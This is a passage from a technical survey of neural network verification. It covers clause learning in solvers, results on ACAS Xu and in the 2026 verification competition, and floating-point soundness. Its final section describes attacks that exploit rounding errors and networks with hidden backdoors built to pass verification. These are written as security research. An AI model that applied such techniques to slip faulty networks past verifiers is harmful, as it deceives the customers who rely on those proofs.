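Most current verifiers alternate bounds and splits in this way, a method called branch and bound. Each node of the search tree is the original query plus the phases chosen so far. The verifier computes bounds at each node and discards the node if the bounds contradict the query. If it finds a real counterexample, it returns sat. Otherwise it chooses an undecided neuron and creates a child node for each phase. It returns unsat when no nodes remain.

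Solving a linear program at every node is slow, so many tools use bound propagation. They enclose each undecided ReLU between an upper and a lower line, then substitute these lines backwards through the layers until the output bound is a linear function of the inputs. For the small network, this gives the bound calculated above, y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, without a linear programming solver.

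The lower line can be vᶠ ≥ s·vᵇ for any slope s between 0 and 1, and the choice of slope affects how tight the resulting bound is. A slope of 0 for both neurons gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. Slopes of 1 and 0 give y ≥ x, which guarantees only y ≥ −1. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes (the α in its name) by gradient steps. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many branches at once.

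Plain branch and bound does not record why a branch failed. If three neuron phases are incompatible and the same three recur under a different choice for some unrelated neuron, the verifier has to prove the incompatibility again.

### Conflict clauses over phases

Clause learning supplies the missing memory. Let aᵢ again mean "neuron i is active". If the constraints of the query become infeasible when neurons 1 and 7 are active and neuron 4 is inactive, the solver learns

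¬a₁ ∨ a₄ ∨ ¬a₇.

The clause prunes any branch that contains all three phases. If a branch contains two of them, the clause forces the third neuron into the opposite phase. In a network with n ReLUs, a clause with c literals excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ of the 2ⁿ phase combinations.

As with any theory solver, the hard part is finding a short explanation of a conflict. In an ordinary tree search, a clause that negates every choice on the failed path is useless, because every later branch already differs from that path in at least one choice.

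When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, Reluplex traces which split is responsible. In an example from Katz and colleagues, a contradiction found after eight nested splits results from the fifth, so Reluplex can undo splits 8, 7 and 6 immediately, without trying their other cases. This back-jumping saves work below the responsible split, but on its own it doesn't learn a clause that the solver can use in the rest of the search.

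Planet does learn clauses. The SAT solver MiniSat chooses the phases, and before each new choice a linear program checks whether the phases so far are compatible with the triangles of the undecided neurons. If they are not, Planet looks for a short explanation by elastic filtering:

1. It loosens the constraint for each chosen phase with a slack variable, which measures how far the constraint is violated.
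2. It minimises a weighted sum of the slack variables. A neuron with zero slack did not contribute to this violation.
3. It forces the largest slack variable to zero, so that this phase is strict again, and solves the program once more.
4. When the program becomes infeasible, the phases made strict along the way are incompatible, and only these go into the clause.

Planet also learns clauses when the linear program is feasible. It finds the solution that minimizes the sum of the outputs of the undecided ReLUs. If all of them could be inactive, this sum would be zero, so a positive minimum means that at least one must be active. For the small network with the requirement y ≥ 0.5, the sum v₁ᶠ + v₂ᶠ is at least 0.5, so Planet can add the clause a₁ ∨ a₂ before making any choice.

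Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions. The SMT solver Yices and the optimiser Gurobi were too slow to be practical on the plain encoding. With Planet's linear approximation added, Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was somewhat faster in most cases. The comparison is uneven because Gurobi is much more polished than the linear solver inside Planet. Even so, the linear approximation seems to have helped more here than the learned clauses. On a digit classifier, Planet proved in under two minutes that changing pixels by up to 8% could not turn a particular 3 into a 4, but at 12% it timed out after four hours. The clauses it learned in the process were long.

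Elastic filtering solves several linear programs for each clause. *DeepCDCL* (2024) moves this work out of the main search. Its solver threads pass infeasible paths to a clause manager, which extracts conflicts in its own threads. The solvers collect any new clauses at the start of their next iteration.

### NeuralSAT

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) argue in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that Reluplex and Planet moved the choice of phase into the theory solver and so lost the main benefits of SMT solving: clause learning, theory propagation and restarts. This is accurate for Reluplex but less so for Planet, where a SAT solver chose the phases and learned clauses. The paper's tool, NeuralSAT, uses the full DPLL(T) loop with bound propagation inside the theory solver.

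The initial Boolean formula has one trivial clause per neuron, aᵢ ∨ ¬aᵢ, so all useful clauses come from the search. After each choice and the unit propagation that follows it, the theory solver checks the linear constraints of the fixed phases with a linear program, leaving out the undecided ReLUs. It then tightens the input bounds and propagates them through the network to see whether the output condition is still possible. Finally, it uses the new bounds to fix the phase of every neuron whose input can no longer change sign. This exhaustive propagation added only about 4% to the running time on average, though for some theories it takes too long.

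Their example has two inputs, x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2], and computes

h₁ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = −h₁ + h₂ − 1.

The query asks for y > 0.

1. With no phase fixed, the bounds give y ≤ 1, which decides nothing.
2. NeuralSAT guesses that neuron 2 is inactive. Then h₂ = 0 and y ≤ −1, a conflict, so it learns the clause a₂.
3. With neuron 2 active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. The input of neuron 1 is now at least 0.5, so neuron 1 must be active as well. The bound on y is 0.5, still undecided.
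4. With both phases fixed, y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. No guess is left to undo, so the answer is unsat.

NeuralSAT needed one guess, and the phase of neuron 1 followed from a bound.

NeuralSAT restarts after exploring 300 nodes or after 50 seconds, keeping its learned clauses but splitting on the neurons in a different order. Duong and colleagues tested this on 60 image-classification queries, after removing any that α,β-CROWN and another branch-and-bound tool, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. They present this as evidence for clause learning combined with restarts, but both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures only the effect of restarts. They argue that restarting without keeping the clauses would gain little, but they did not test such a version, which would have shown how much the clauses contribute.

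Later versions of NeuralSAT have kept the design. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists a parallel search, new restart strategies and the use of neuron stability as additions. The use of neuron stability comes from *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), which exploits neurons whose phase cannot change. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still describe NeuralSAT as clause learning with a theory solver based on abstraction.

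### Clauses from unsat proofs

When a linear program is infeasible, the solver can produce a short proof consisting of multipliers that combine the equations into one that contradicts the bounds. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) suggested using these multipliers to generate conflict clauses during the search. PICID, which combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL, now does this. Because the proof lists the bounds it relies on, the solver can find a first explanation without solving more linear programs.

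The small network shows how this works. Suppose a solver that uses only intervals asks for y ≥ 1.5 and guesses that neuron 1 is active. Write g₁ for the gap v₁ᶠ − v₁ᵇ, which is zero when the neuron is active. Combining the network's equations gives

y = x + g₁ + v₂ᶠ.

The three terms on the right have the upper bounds x ≤ 1, g₁ ≤ 0 and v₂ᶠ ≤ 0, which together imply y ≤ 1, a contradiction. PICID would then trace each bound to its source. The first belongs to the query and adds nothing to the clause. The second comes from the guess, so ¬a₁ goes into the clause. The third is a lemma that the solver derived earlier, and its proof depends on the same guess, since an active neuron 1 means x ≥ 0 and therefore −x ≤ 0. So the learned clause is just ¬a₁. If the solver had first guessed the phases of ten other neurons, those phases would not appear in the clause.

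The tracing procedure comes from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to delete lemmas that a proof does not need. The procedure numbers the lemmas in order and lets each depend only on earlier ones, to avoid circular explanations. A further step looks for a minimal set of lemmas that still yields the contradiction, which tends to shorten the clause.

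Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that produces the same kind of proof. Across four benchmarks, PICID was on average between 2.3 and 5 times faster on unsat queries. On sat queries, it ran at between 0.66 and 2.9 times the speed of the Marabou version. PICID also combines Marabou's method of choosing splits with one from SAT solving, so the learned clauses may not account for all of the speed-up. PICID solved 137 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, while NeuralSAT solved all of them. PICID leaves out the stronger forms of bound propagation because they are hard to prove correct step by step, and its better conflict explanations did not make up for the weaker bounds.

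### Reusing conflicts across related queries

People often run many similar queries on one network. For example, they find the largest radius within which a classifier is robust by binary search, with a new query at each step. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) carries clauses over from one query to the next.

Reusing a learned conflict in a new query requires the new query to be a refinement of the old one. Both must concern the same network, and the new query's input region and undesired output region must each lie inside the corresponding region of the old query. Reuse is then sound because any input that satisfied the new query with the forbidden combination of phases would also satisfy the old query with those phases, and the solver has already shown that to be impossible.

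The condition is easy to violate. In the small network, no x in [−1, 1] gives y ≥ 1.5, whether neuron 2 is active or inactive, so the clause ¬a₂ is valid. It remains valid on [−0.5, 0.5]. On [−2, 1], however, x = −2 is a counterexample in which neuron 2 is active, and reusing ¬a₂ would make the solver miss it.

Elsaleh and colleagues added a component to Marabou that stores conflicts by query. When a new query starts, the component loads the conflict clauses from every query that the new one refines into a fresh copy of CaDiCaL. At each node of the search tree, Marabou first computes its usual bounds and then passes the phases fixed so far to CaDiCaL. If these phases violate the clauses, Marabou drops the node. If the clauses imply further phases, Marabou adds them as bounds. When Marabou itself finds a node infeasible, the component records the choices on the path to that node as a new conflict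 clause. This clause can help only in later queries, which may split on the neurons in a different order.

They tried this on three tasks:

- finding the robustness radius around images of handwritten digits;
- verifying a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller, by halving the input region whenever a query timed out;
- explaining the classification of a traffic sign by a small set of pixels that guarantees the label however the others change.

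| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts recorded | Prunings and implied phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Sufficient pixels | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels | 92.1 | 2.3 |

All figures except the numbers solved are averages per task. The speed-ups are 1.35 for the radius and 1.92 for input splitting, where every half is a refinement of the region it came from. In the binary search, conflicts from an unsat query are not reused, because the next radius is larger and they need not hold there. The final size of the explanations barely changed, although the solver reached small sets sooner. The second and third rows leave out cases where reuse could not help. Of the 680 certificate queries, 189 needed no input splitting, and only 70 of the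 1,000 traffic signs produced any reusable conflicts. Very few recorded clauses ever took effect, but one that does can remove a large part of the search tree.

The refinement condition fails when the network changes. Developers often compress a trained network by rounding its weights (quantization) or deleting connections (pruning), and want to avoid verifying the result from scratch. If rounding changed the weight out of neuron 1 in the small network from 1 to 2, the input x = 1 would produce an output of 2, and the old clause ¬a₁ would be wrong.

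In *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023) concluded that ordinary clause reuse does not suit re-verifying a network after its weights change, since a small change affects nearly every constraint. Their solver, DeepInc, returns to each point where the old search ended, rebuilds the tableau with the new weights, and checks whether the row that gave the contradiction still gives one.

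Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, keep the conflicts from the original network but test each one before relying on it. They reduce every conflict to a minimal unsat core, which is an infeasible set of constraints that becomes feasible if any member is removed. Each core involves only a few neurons, so checking it on the compressed network usually takes little computation. If the core is still infeasible, it prunes the search as before. If not, the solver searches the part of the tree that the core used to exclude.

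How many cores survive depends on the compression. For quantized ACAS Xu networks, at least 90% of the cores remained valid in every case, and all of them remained valid in 17.4% of cases. For small digit classifiers with a fifth of their connections removed, more than 80% survived in about half the cases, but fewer than 20% survived in one case out of six. Li and Li report average speed-ups of 14.1 times for quantization and 9.2 times for pruning. Their baseline was their own simple combination of a SAT solver and a linear solver, so these results are not evidence of an advantage over current verifiers. In three of the pruned cases, reusing the old cores misdirected the search and made it much slower.

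### When learning pays

An alternative to learning clauses is to compute bounds for more branches. On a set of 60 queries, NeuralSAT solved 58, while α,β-CROWN solved all 60 without learning clauses. A learned clause saves time only if the search would otherwise return to the same combination of phases, which is more likely when few neurons cause each conflict. Duong and colleagues found that clauses averaged 16 literals on the largest network they tested, which had 62,464 neurons. A clause of that length excludes an enormous number of combinations, but the search might never have reached most of them, because fixing a few phases often lets the bounds determine the rest.

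Conflict learning helps most on hard unsat queries, where the search runs long enough to revisit old conflicts, and across restarts or sequences of related queries. It helps little when the first relaxation refutes the query or the search finds a counterexample early. It also fails when every conflict involves most of the network, as with |x₁| + … + |xₘ| under interval bounds.

Cutting planes bring some of the benefit to branch and bound. Give each neuron a number zᵢ that is 1 if it is active and 0 if it is inactive, and let the relaxation use any value in between. The clause ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂ then becomes the linear inequality

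z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1.

In the small network, each neuron's output is at most zᵢ, because an inactive neuron outputs 0 and an active one at most 1. The inequality therefore lowers the interval bound on y from 2 to 1 while both phases are still open, whereas the clause has no effect until one of them is fixed. Some branch-and-bound verifiers infer such inequalities from branches they have already refuted. As with clauses, they first try to drop phases that were not used in the refutation, since a shorter inequality cuts off more of the relaxation. But every inequality they keep adds to the computation needed for the bounds at each later node.

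## What the solvers have verified and how fast

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu in 2017. The annual competition still uses the same networks and properties, so readers can compare solvers nine years apart on nearly identical queries.

### Ten properties of a collision avoidance system

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is near. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers chose nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. Each network outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and one each for a weak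 left, weak right, strong left and strong right turn. Weak turns are 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns are 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The times and splits below are totals over the queries that finished.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Seconds | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
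| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 82,882 | 372,903 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: advice is never clear of conflict | 42 | All proved | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: advice is never clear of conflict | 42 | All proved | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 19,355 | 58,914 |
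| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, on a different network: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 19,944 | 88,520 |

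Reluplex answered 166 of the 171 queries in a little over ten days of computing. It averaged about 2.7 hours per network for property 1, which allows every direction and heading, and 5 minutes for property 4, which confines the intruder to a narrow strip ahead.

A violated property can mean that the property was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after an earlier turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later found acceptable, so the 35 violations of property 2 were not faults. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, and it confirmed a disagreement with the original lookup table that had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

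The study also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points of one network, for five radii δ between 0.01 and 0.1.

| Point | Largest δ proved robust | Smallest δ with a counterexample | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1,064 |
| 2 | 0.1 | None found | About 7,400 |
| 3 | 0.1 | None found | 1,452 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2,810 |
| 5 | 0.1 | None found | 20,462 |

At point 5, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1, more than 2,000 times as long. Global robustness, which compares the outputs on any two nearby inputs, could be verified only on small networks.

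### Reluplex against general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues compared their solver with existing software on two of the networks, using eight simple queries about whether one output could reach a given constant. Every solver had four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved | Seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
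| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 |

The first four are SMT solvers. Katz and colleagues attribute their poor results to their lack of built-in ReLU support and their use of exact fractions. Gurobi finished quickly when it could avoid splitting and timed out otherwise.

All eight queries in the comparison were satisfiable, so it did not test whether any solver could prove a property. The Gurobi encoding was also weak. It gave each neuron a pair of 0/1 variables and used a very large constant M to switch off the constraints of the phase not chosen. With a large M, the relaxation barely constrains a neuron's output until the solver fixes its phase. Later tools calculate tight bounds first and use those in place of M, which makes mixed integer solvers much more competitive.

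### The same properties in 2026

The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues list the run times by query number only. The comparison below between the 2017 run times and those of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore assumes that the queries are numbered in the order of the properties, as the totals suggest.

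| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 394,517 s for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | About 73 s for all 45 |
| 5 | 19,355 s | 3.2 s |
| 6 | 180,288 s | 10.3 s |
| 7 | Timed out | 1.8 s, violated |
| 8 | 40,102 s | 1.4 s, violated |
| 9 | 99,634 s | 2.1 s |
| 10 | 19,944 s | 1.6 s |

The 2026 times leave out start-up, which takes PyRAT about 7.5 seconds. Property 7, which Reluplex could not decide, is false because the network sometimes advises a strong turn despite a large vertical separation. Six tools found a counterexample, the fastest in 0.37 seconds.

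Better hardware accounts for part of the speed-up, since PyRAT had a graphics processor and 32 virtual processors. But nnenum, which ran without a graphics processor, also proved property 1 on every network, in at most 78 seconds each. It solves its linear programs with GLPK, the same library that Reluplex used. Much of the gain must therefore come from better algorithms, although nnenum had 64 virtual processors and gave one wrong answer elsewhere in this benchmark.

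In 2017, Katz and colleagues excluded three networks from properties 3 and 4, and the 2026 tools found counterexamples to both properties on all three. These violations are expected because the networks cover encounters with at least 60 seconds until the loss of vertical separation and no previous turn, where "clear of conflict" is presumably good advice. For property 2, Reluplex reported a violation on one network where the 2026 tools proved that there is none.

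### How the competition scores its tools

A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. There is no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100. All tools run on cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limits within a benchmark usually add up to about six hours.

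Every benchmark has the same weight, so a query in a small benchmark counts for much more than one in a large benchmark. The best tool received 100 points for answering 36 traffic-sign queries and 100 points for answering 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers.

The regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
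| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |
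| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 |

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not take part and is also missing from the list of participants in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The ranking therefore does not show how it would compare with the other solvers.

NeuralSAT, the DPLL(T) tool, fell to fourth place after coming second in 2025. Both competition reports list the same code version for it, so the fall probably reflects progress by other tools. Penalties for wrong answers also reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks where its correct answers alone would have earned about 140 points, enough for third place.

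Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, over two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The agent wrote the code, mostly running the Opus 4.8 model. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck combines mostly known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on the graphics processor. It answered only 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research, and received no penalties in the regular track. The same laboratory's older tool, nnenum, finished eleventh.

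### Why bound propagation overtook simplex

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools, as in the year before, combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Bound propagation can handle many branches at once, whereas simplex is hard to speed up on graphics processors because each pivot starts from the tableau the previous one produced. The bounds on each branch may be looser than those from a linear program, but the tool can examine far more branches in the same time.

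Memory is another obstacle. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests a bound-computing system on 44 networks. The largest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 13.6 million neurons. Reluplex's encoding of a network that size would have about 27 million variables and a tableau with more than 13 million rows. Bound propagation can work through the network layer by layer and doesn't need a tableau.

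The competition tool SuperSimple shows how well bounds work without splitting. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then computes bounds once with a standard method and once with adjusted slopes, and stops without an answer if neither settles the query. It answered 1,551 of the 3,373 queries and received penalties for 14 others. On ACAS Xu, it answered 92 of 186.

Another simple method works for ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs. A tool can cut the input region into smaller boxes, each with tighter bounds, instead of splitting on 300 neurons. Agate, an unfinished tool that uses plain interval bounds, proved 85 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties this way. The method is impractical for images with thousands of pixels.

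Exact solvers remain useful as components. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds and then passes the query to a mixed integer solver, which handles the remaining phases jointly and exactly. Vibecheck also uses mixed integer programming, and Bright can pass individual branches to an exact solver. Clause learning is also competitive on some hard queries. On one image classifier, NeuralSAT proved five properties that Vibecheck either proved more slowly or failed to prove. But NeuralSAT also computes its bounds by propagation, so this result doesn't support returning to simplex.

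### Where the tools run out of time

The clearest current limit is that α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per query, left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers unanswered. Konstantin Kaulen had trained all six networks with a method intended to make them provably robust, so the conditions were favourable for verification.

There are so many timeouts that it is unclear which network is better. For changes of up to 2 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, α,β-CROWN certified the following shares of 10,000 test images.

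| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Certified robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Seven layers, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The narrower network looks more robust, but if every property that timed out were true, the wider network would be ahead, with 74.61% of its properties true against 72.62%. A designer who selects networks by certified accuracy may therefore be choosing the ones that are easy to verify.

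Kaulen turned 60 of these queries into a competition benchmark, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to answer in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds for one query that no other tool answered, so at least some of the unsolved queries are hard only for particular methods.

### What the verified properties cover

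The networks in the competition range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The large sizes can be misleading, because the properties proved about these networks concern small regions around individual inputs. Some queries in the VGGNet16 benchmark change a single pixel of one photograph, although others allow tiny changes to all 150,528 input values. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the allowed camera movement can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

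Most properties verified over a whole operating range concern controllers with few inputs. One benchmark tests whether safety certificates for control systems are valid throughout a bounded state space of two to six dimensions, and three tools solved all 12 of its queries. Even these proofs cover only the property stated in the query. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, show that the networks give particular advice in particular situations, but not that aircraft following the advice avoid collisions, which Katz and colleagues left for further work.

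The sentence-classifier benchmark comes closest to language models. Its networks have 128 hidden neurons and decide, for example, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. Their input is a list of 30 numbers derived from the output of Sentence-BERT, a language model that the tools do not analyze. Each test uses the smallest box containing the points for several rewordings of a sentence, and the tools check whether the classifier gives the right label throughout the box. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. A proof covers a new rewording only if Sentence-BERT maps it to a point inside the box.

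### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, whose attention layers weigh parts of the input against one another. To compute the weights, a layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then applies a softmax function. Neither step is piecewise linear.

The competition's transformer benchmark is small. It has two image classifiers, each with about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and its designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The queries allow each pixel to change by 1 out of 255 levels. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT reported proofs of all 200, but the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof.

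Research on larger transformers continued throughout 2026. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), which optimises over the softmax exactly, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) aim to treat attention more tightly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes using a simpler kind of machine, the weighted automaton, as a step towards verifying language models.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses the more limited question of whether a finding about an attention head, such as which word it attends to most, still holds when the input varies. The method is designed for models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards. In a test on BERT-tiny, two heads looked the same when every small change to the input was allowed, but differed when the inputs were modelled on actual paraphrases. For language, the choice of which inputs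 to cover may therefore matter as much as the strength of the solver. None of the competition's benchmarks tests what text a language model will produce.

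## Rounding errors, wrong answers and checkable proofs

The soundness proof for Reluplex covers a calculus that uses exact arithmetic. The program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results, so it can return unsat for a query that has a solution. The deployed network also rounds, and it usually performs operations in a different order from the solver.

### Rounding inside the solver

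General-purpose SMT solvers avoid rounding by computing with exact fractions. Katz and colleagues decided against this because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of pivots. Each pivot multiplies and divides, so the numerators and denominators can become very long.

Reluplex uses double-precision arithmetic with some safeguards against rounding errors. Where possible, it avoids pivots that divide by very small numbers, because these magnify earlier errors. After every 5,000 pivots, it adds up how far the current values are from satisfying the query's original equations. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the current tableau from the initial one by a short series of pivots. These pivots also introduce rounding errors, but there are far fewer of them than in the search so far. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

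Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. One reason is that the check measures only the current assignment. As they describe it, a rebuild restores the tableau's coefficients but not the bounds the solver has already derived from slightly wrong rows. If rounding turns an upper bound of 10⁻⁹ on a neuron's input into a negative number, the solver treats the neuron as inactive and may discard the only branch with a counterexample.

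### Verified networks that still fail

Such errors are tiny, but an attacker can look for inputs where they matter. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this with two image classifiers and MIPVerify, a verifier that encodes each query as a mixed integer problem for Gurobi. Their attack has three steps:

1. Take an image that MIPVerify certifies as robust, and darken it until it only just passes.
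2. Among the permitted variations of the darkened image, find one where the correct label's lead over the others is almost as small as possible.
3. Make random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of this variation, keeping those that shrink the lead, until the network gives the wrong label.

The last step works because rounding errors make the output fluctuate even when the input changes very little. Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five PyTorch implementations of the network's convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image inside the region that MIPVerify had certified. They found one in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors.

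Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 but claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, guarantees nothing, since a network can amplify rounding errors by any factor. They designed a network to fool CROWN, an early bound-propagation method that α,β-CROWN builds on. In real arithmetic, one of the network's neurons always outputs 0, and the label depends on whether that output exceeds 10⁻⁷. CROWN proved that the label could not change, but Jia and Rinard found inputs that changed it in all five implementations. They point out that a supplier could hide such a fault in a network that a customer accepts because it passed verification.

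A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its bounds always enclose the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this does not make it sound for the deployed network. For example, suppose the output neuron of the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) also adds the constants 2²⁴ and −2²⁴. In real arithmetic the constants cancel and f(x) = |x|, so a verifier that cancels them first obtains the exact bounds 0.5 and 1 for 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1. But if a device works in single precision and adds 2²⁴ to |x| before subtracting it, the sum rounds to 2²⁴, because the next number in that format is 2²⁴ + 2. The device then outputs 0 for every x in the interval.

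Using exact fractions in the verifier would not help here, since exact arithmetic also gives |x|. On parallel hardware, the order of additions may change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks with backdoors triggered by the order of operations and the numerical precision. These networks behave normally in most environments but misclassify inputs in the one the attacker chose. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They contrast this with a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues, which exploited numerical weaknesses in the verifier's mixed integer solver. Bound-propagation verifiers that round outwards do not have those weaknesses.

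The researchers in all of these experiments were deliberately searching for failures, so a figure like 82 out of 320 does not measure how often verified networks fail by accident. Accidental failures do occur, and Jia and Rinard note that other researchers had already seen occasional wrong results from Reluplex and MIPVerify on large benchmarks.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The annual competition gives some idea of how often tools return wrong answers when nobody is attacking them, although its results rarely show whether rounding or an ordinary bug caused the error. When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that returned sat to justify its answer, which Ladner and colleagues count as correct exactly when its counterexample is valid. This rule is sensible because a counterexample is easy to check, but it accepts every unsat answer that no tool has refuted.

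The tool SobolBox, for example, estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimisation, and returns unsat if the estimated range excludes a violation. Its own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with 204 proven properties and penalised it for only two answers.

SoundnessBench is a benchmark designed to expose false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team built 60 queries on two image-sized networks and planted counterexamples in some of them, choosing ones that are hard to find by following gradients. SuperSimple, which searches by following gradients, found none. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. Five tools each proved 14 properties, so presumably 14 are true and the other 46 queries have counterexamples. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark and α,β-CROWN one.

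Over the whole regular track, the penalties were as follows.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
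| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

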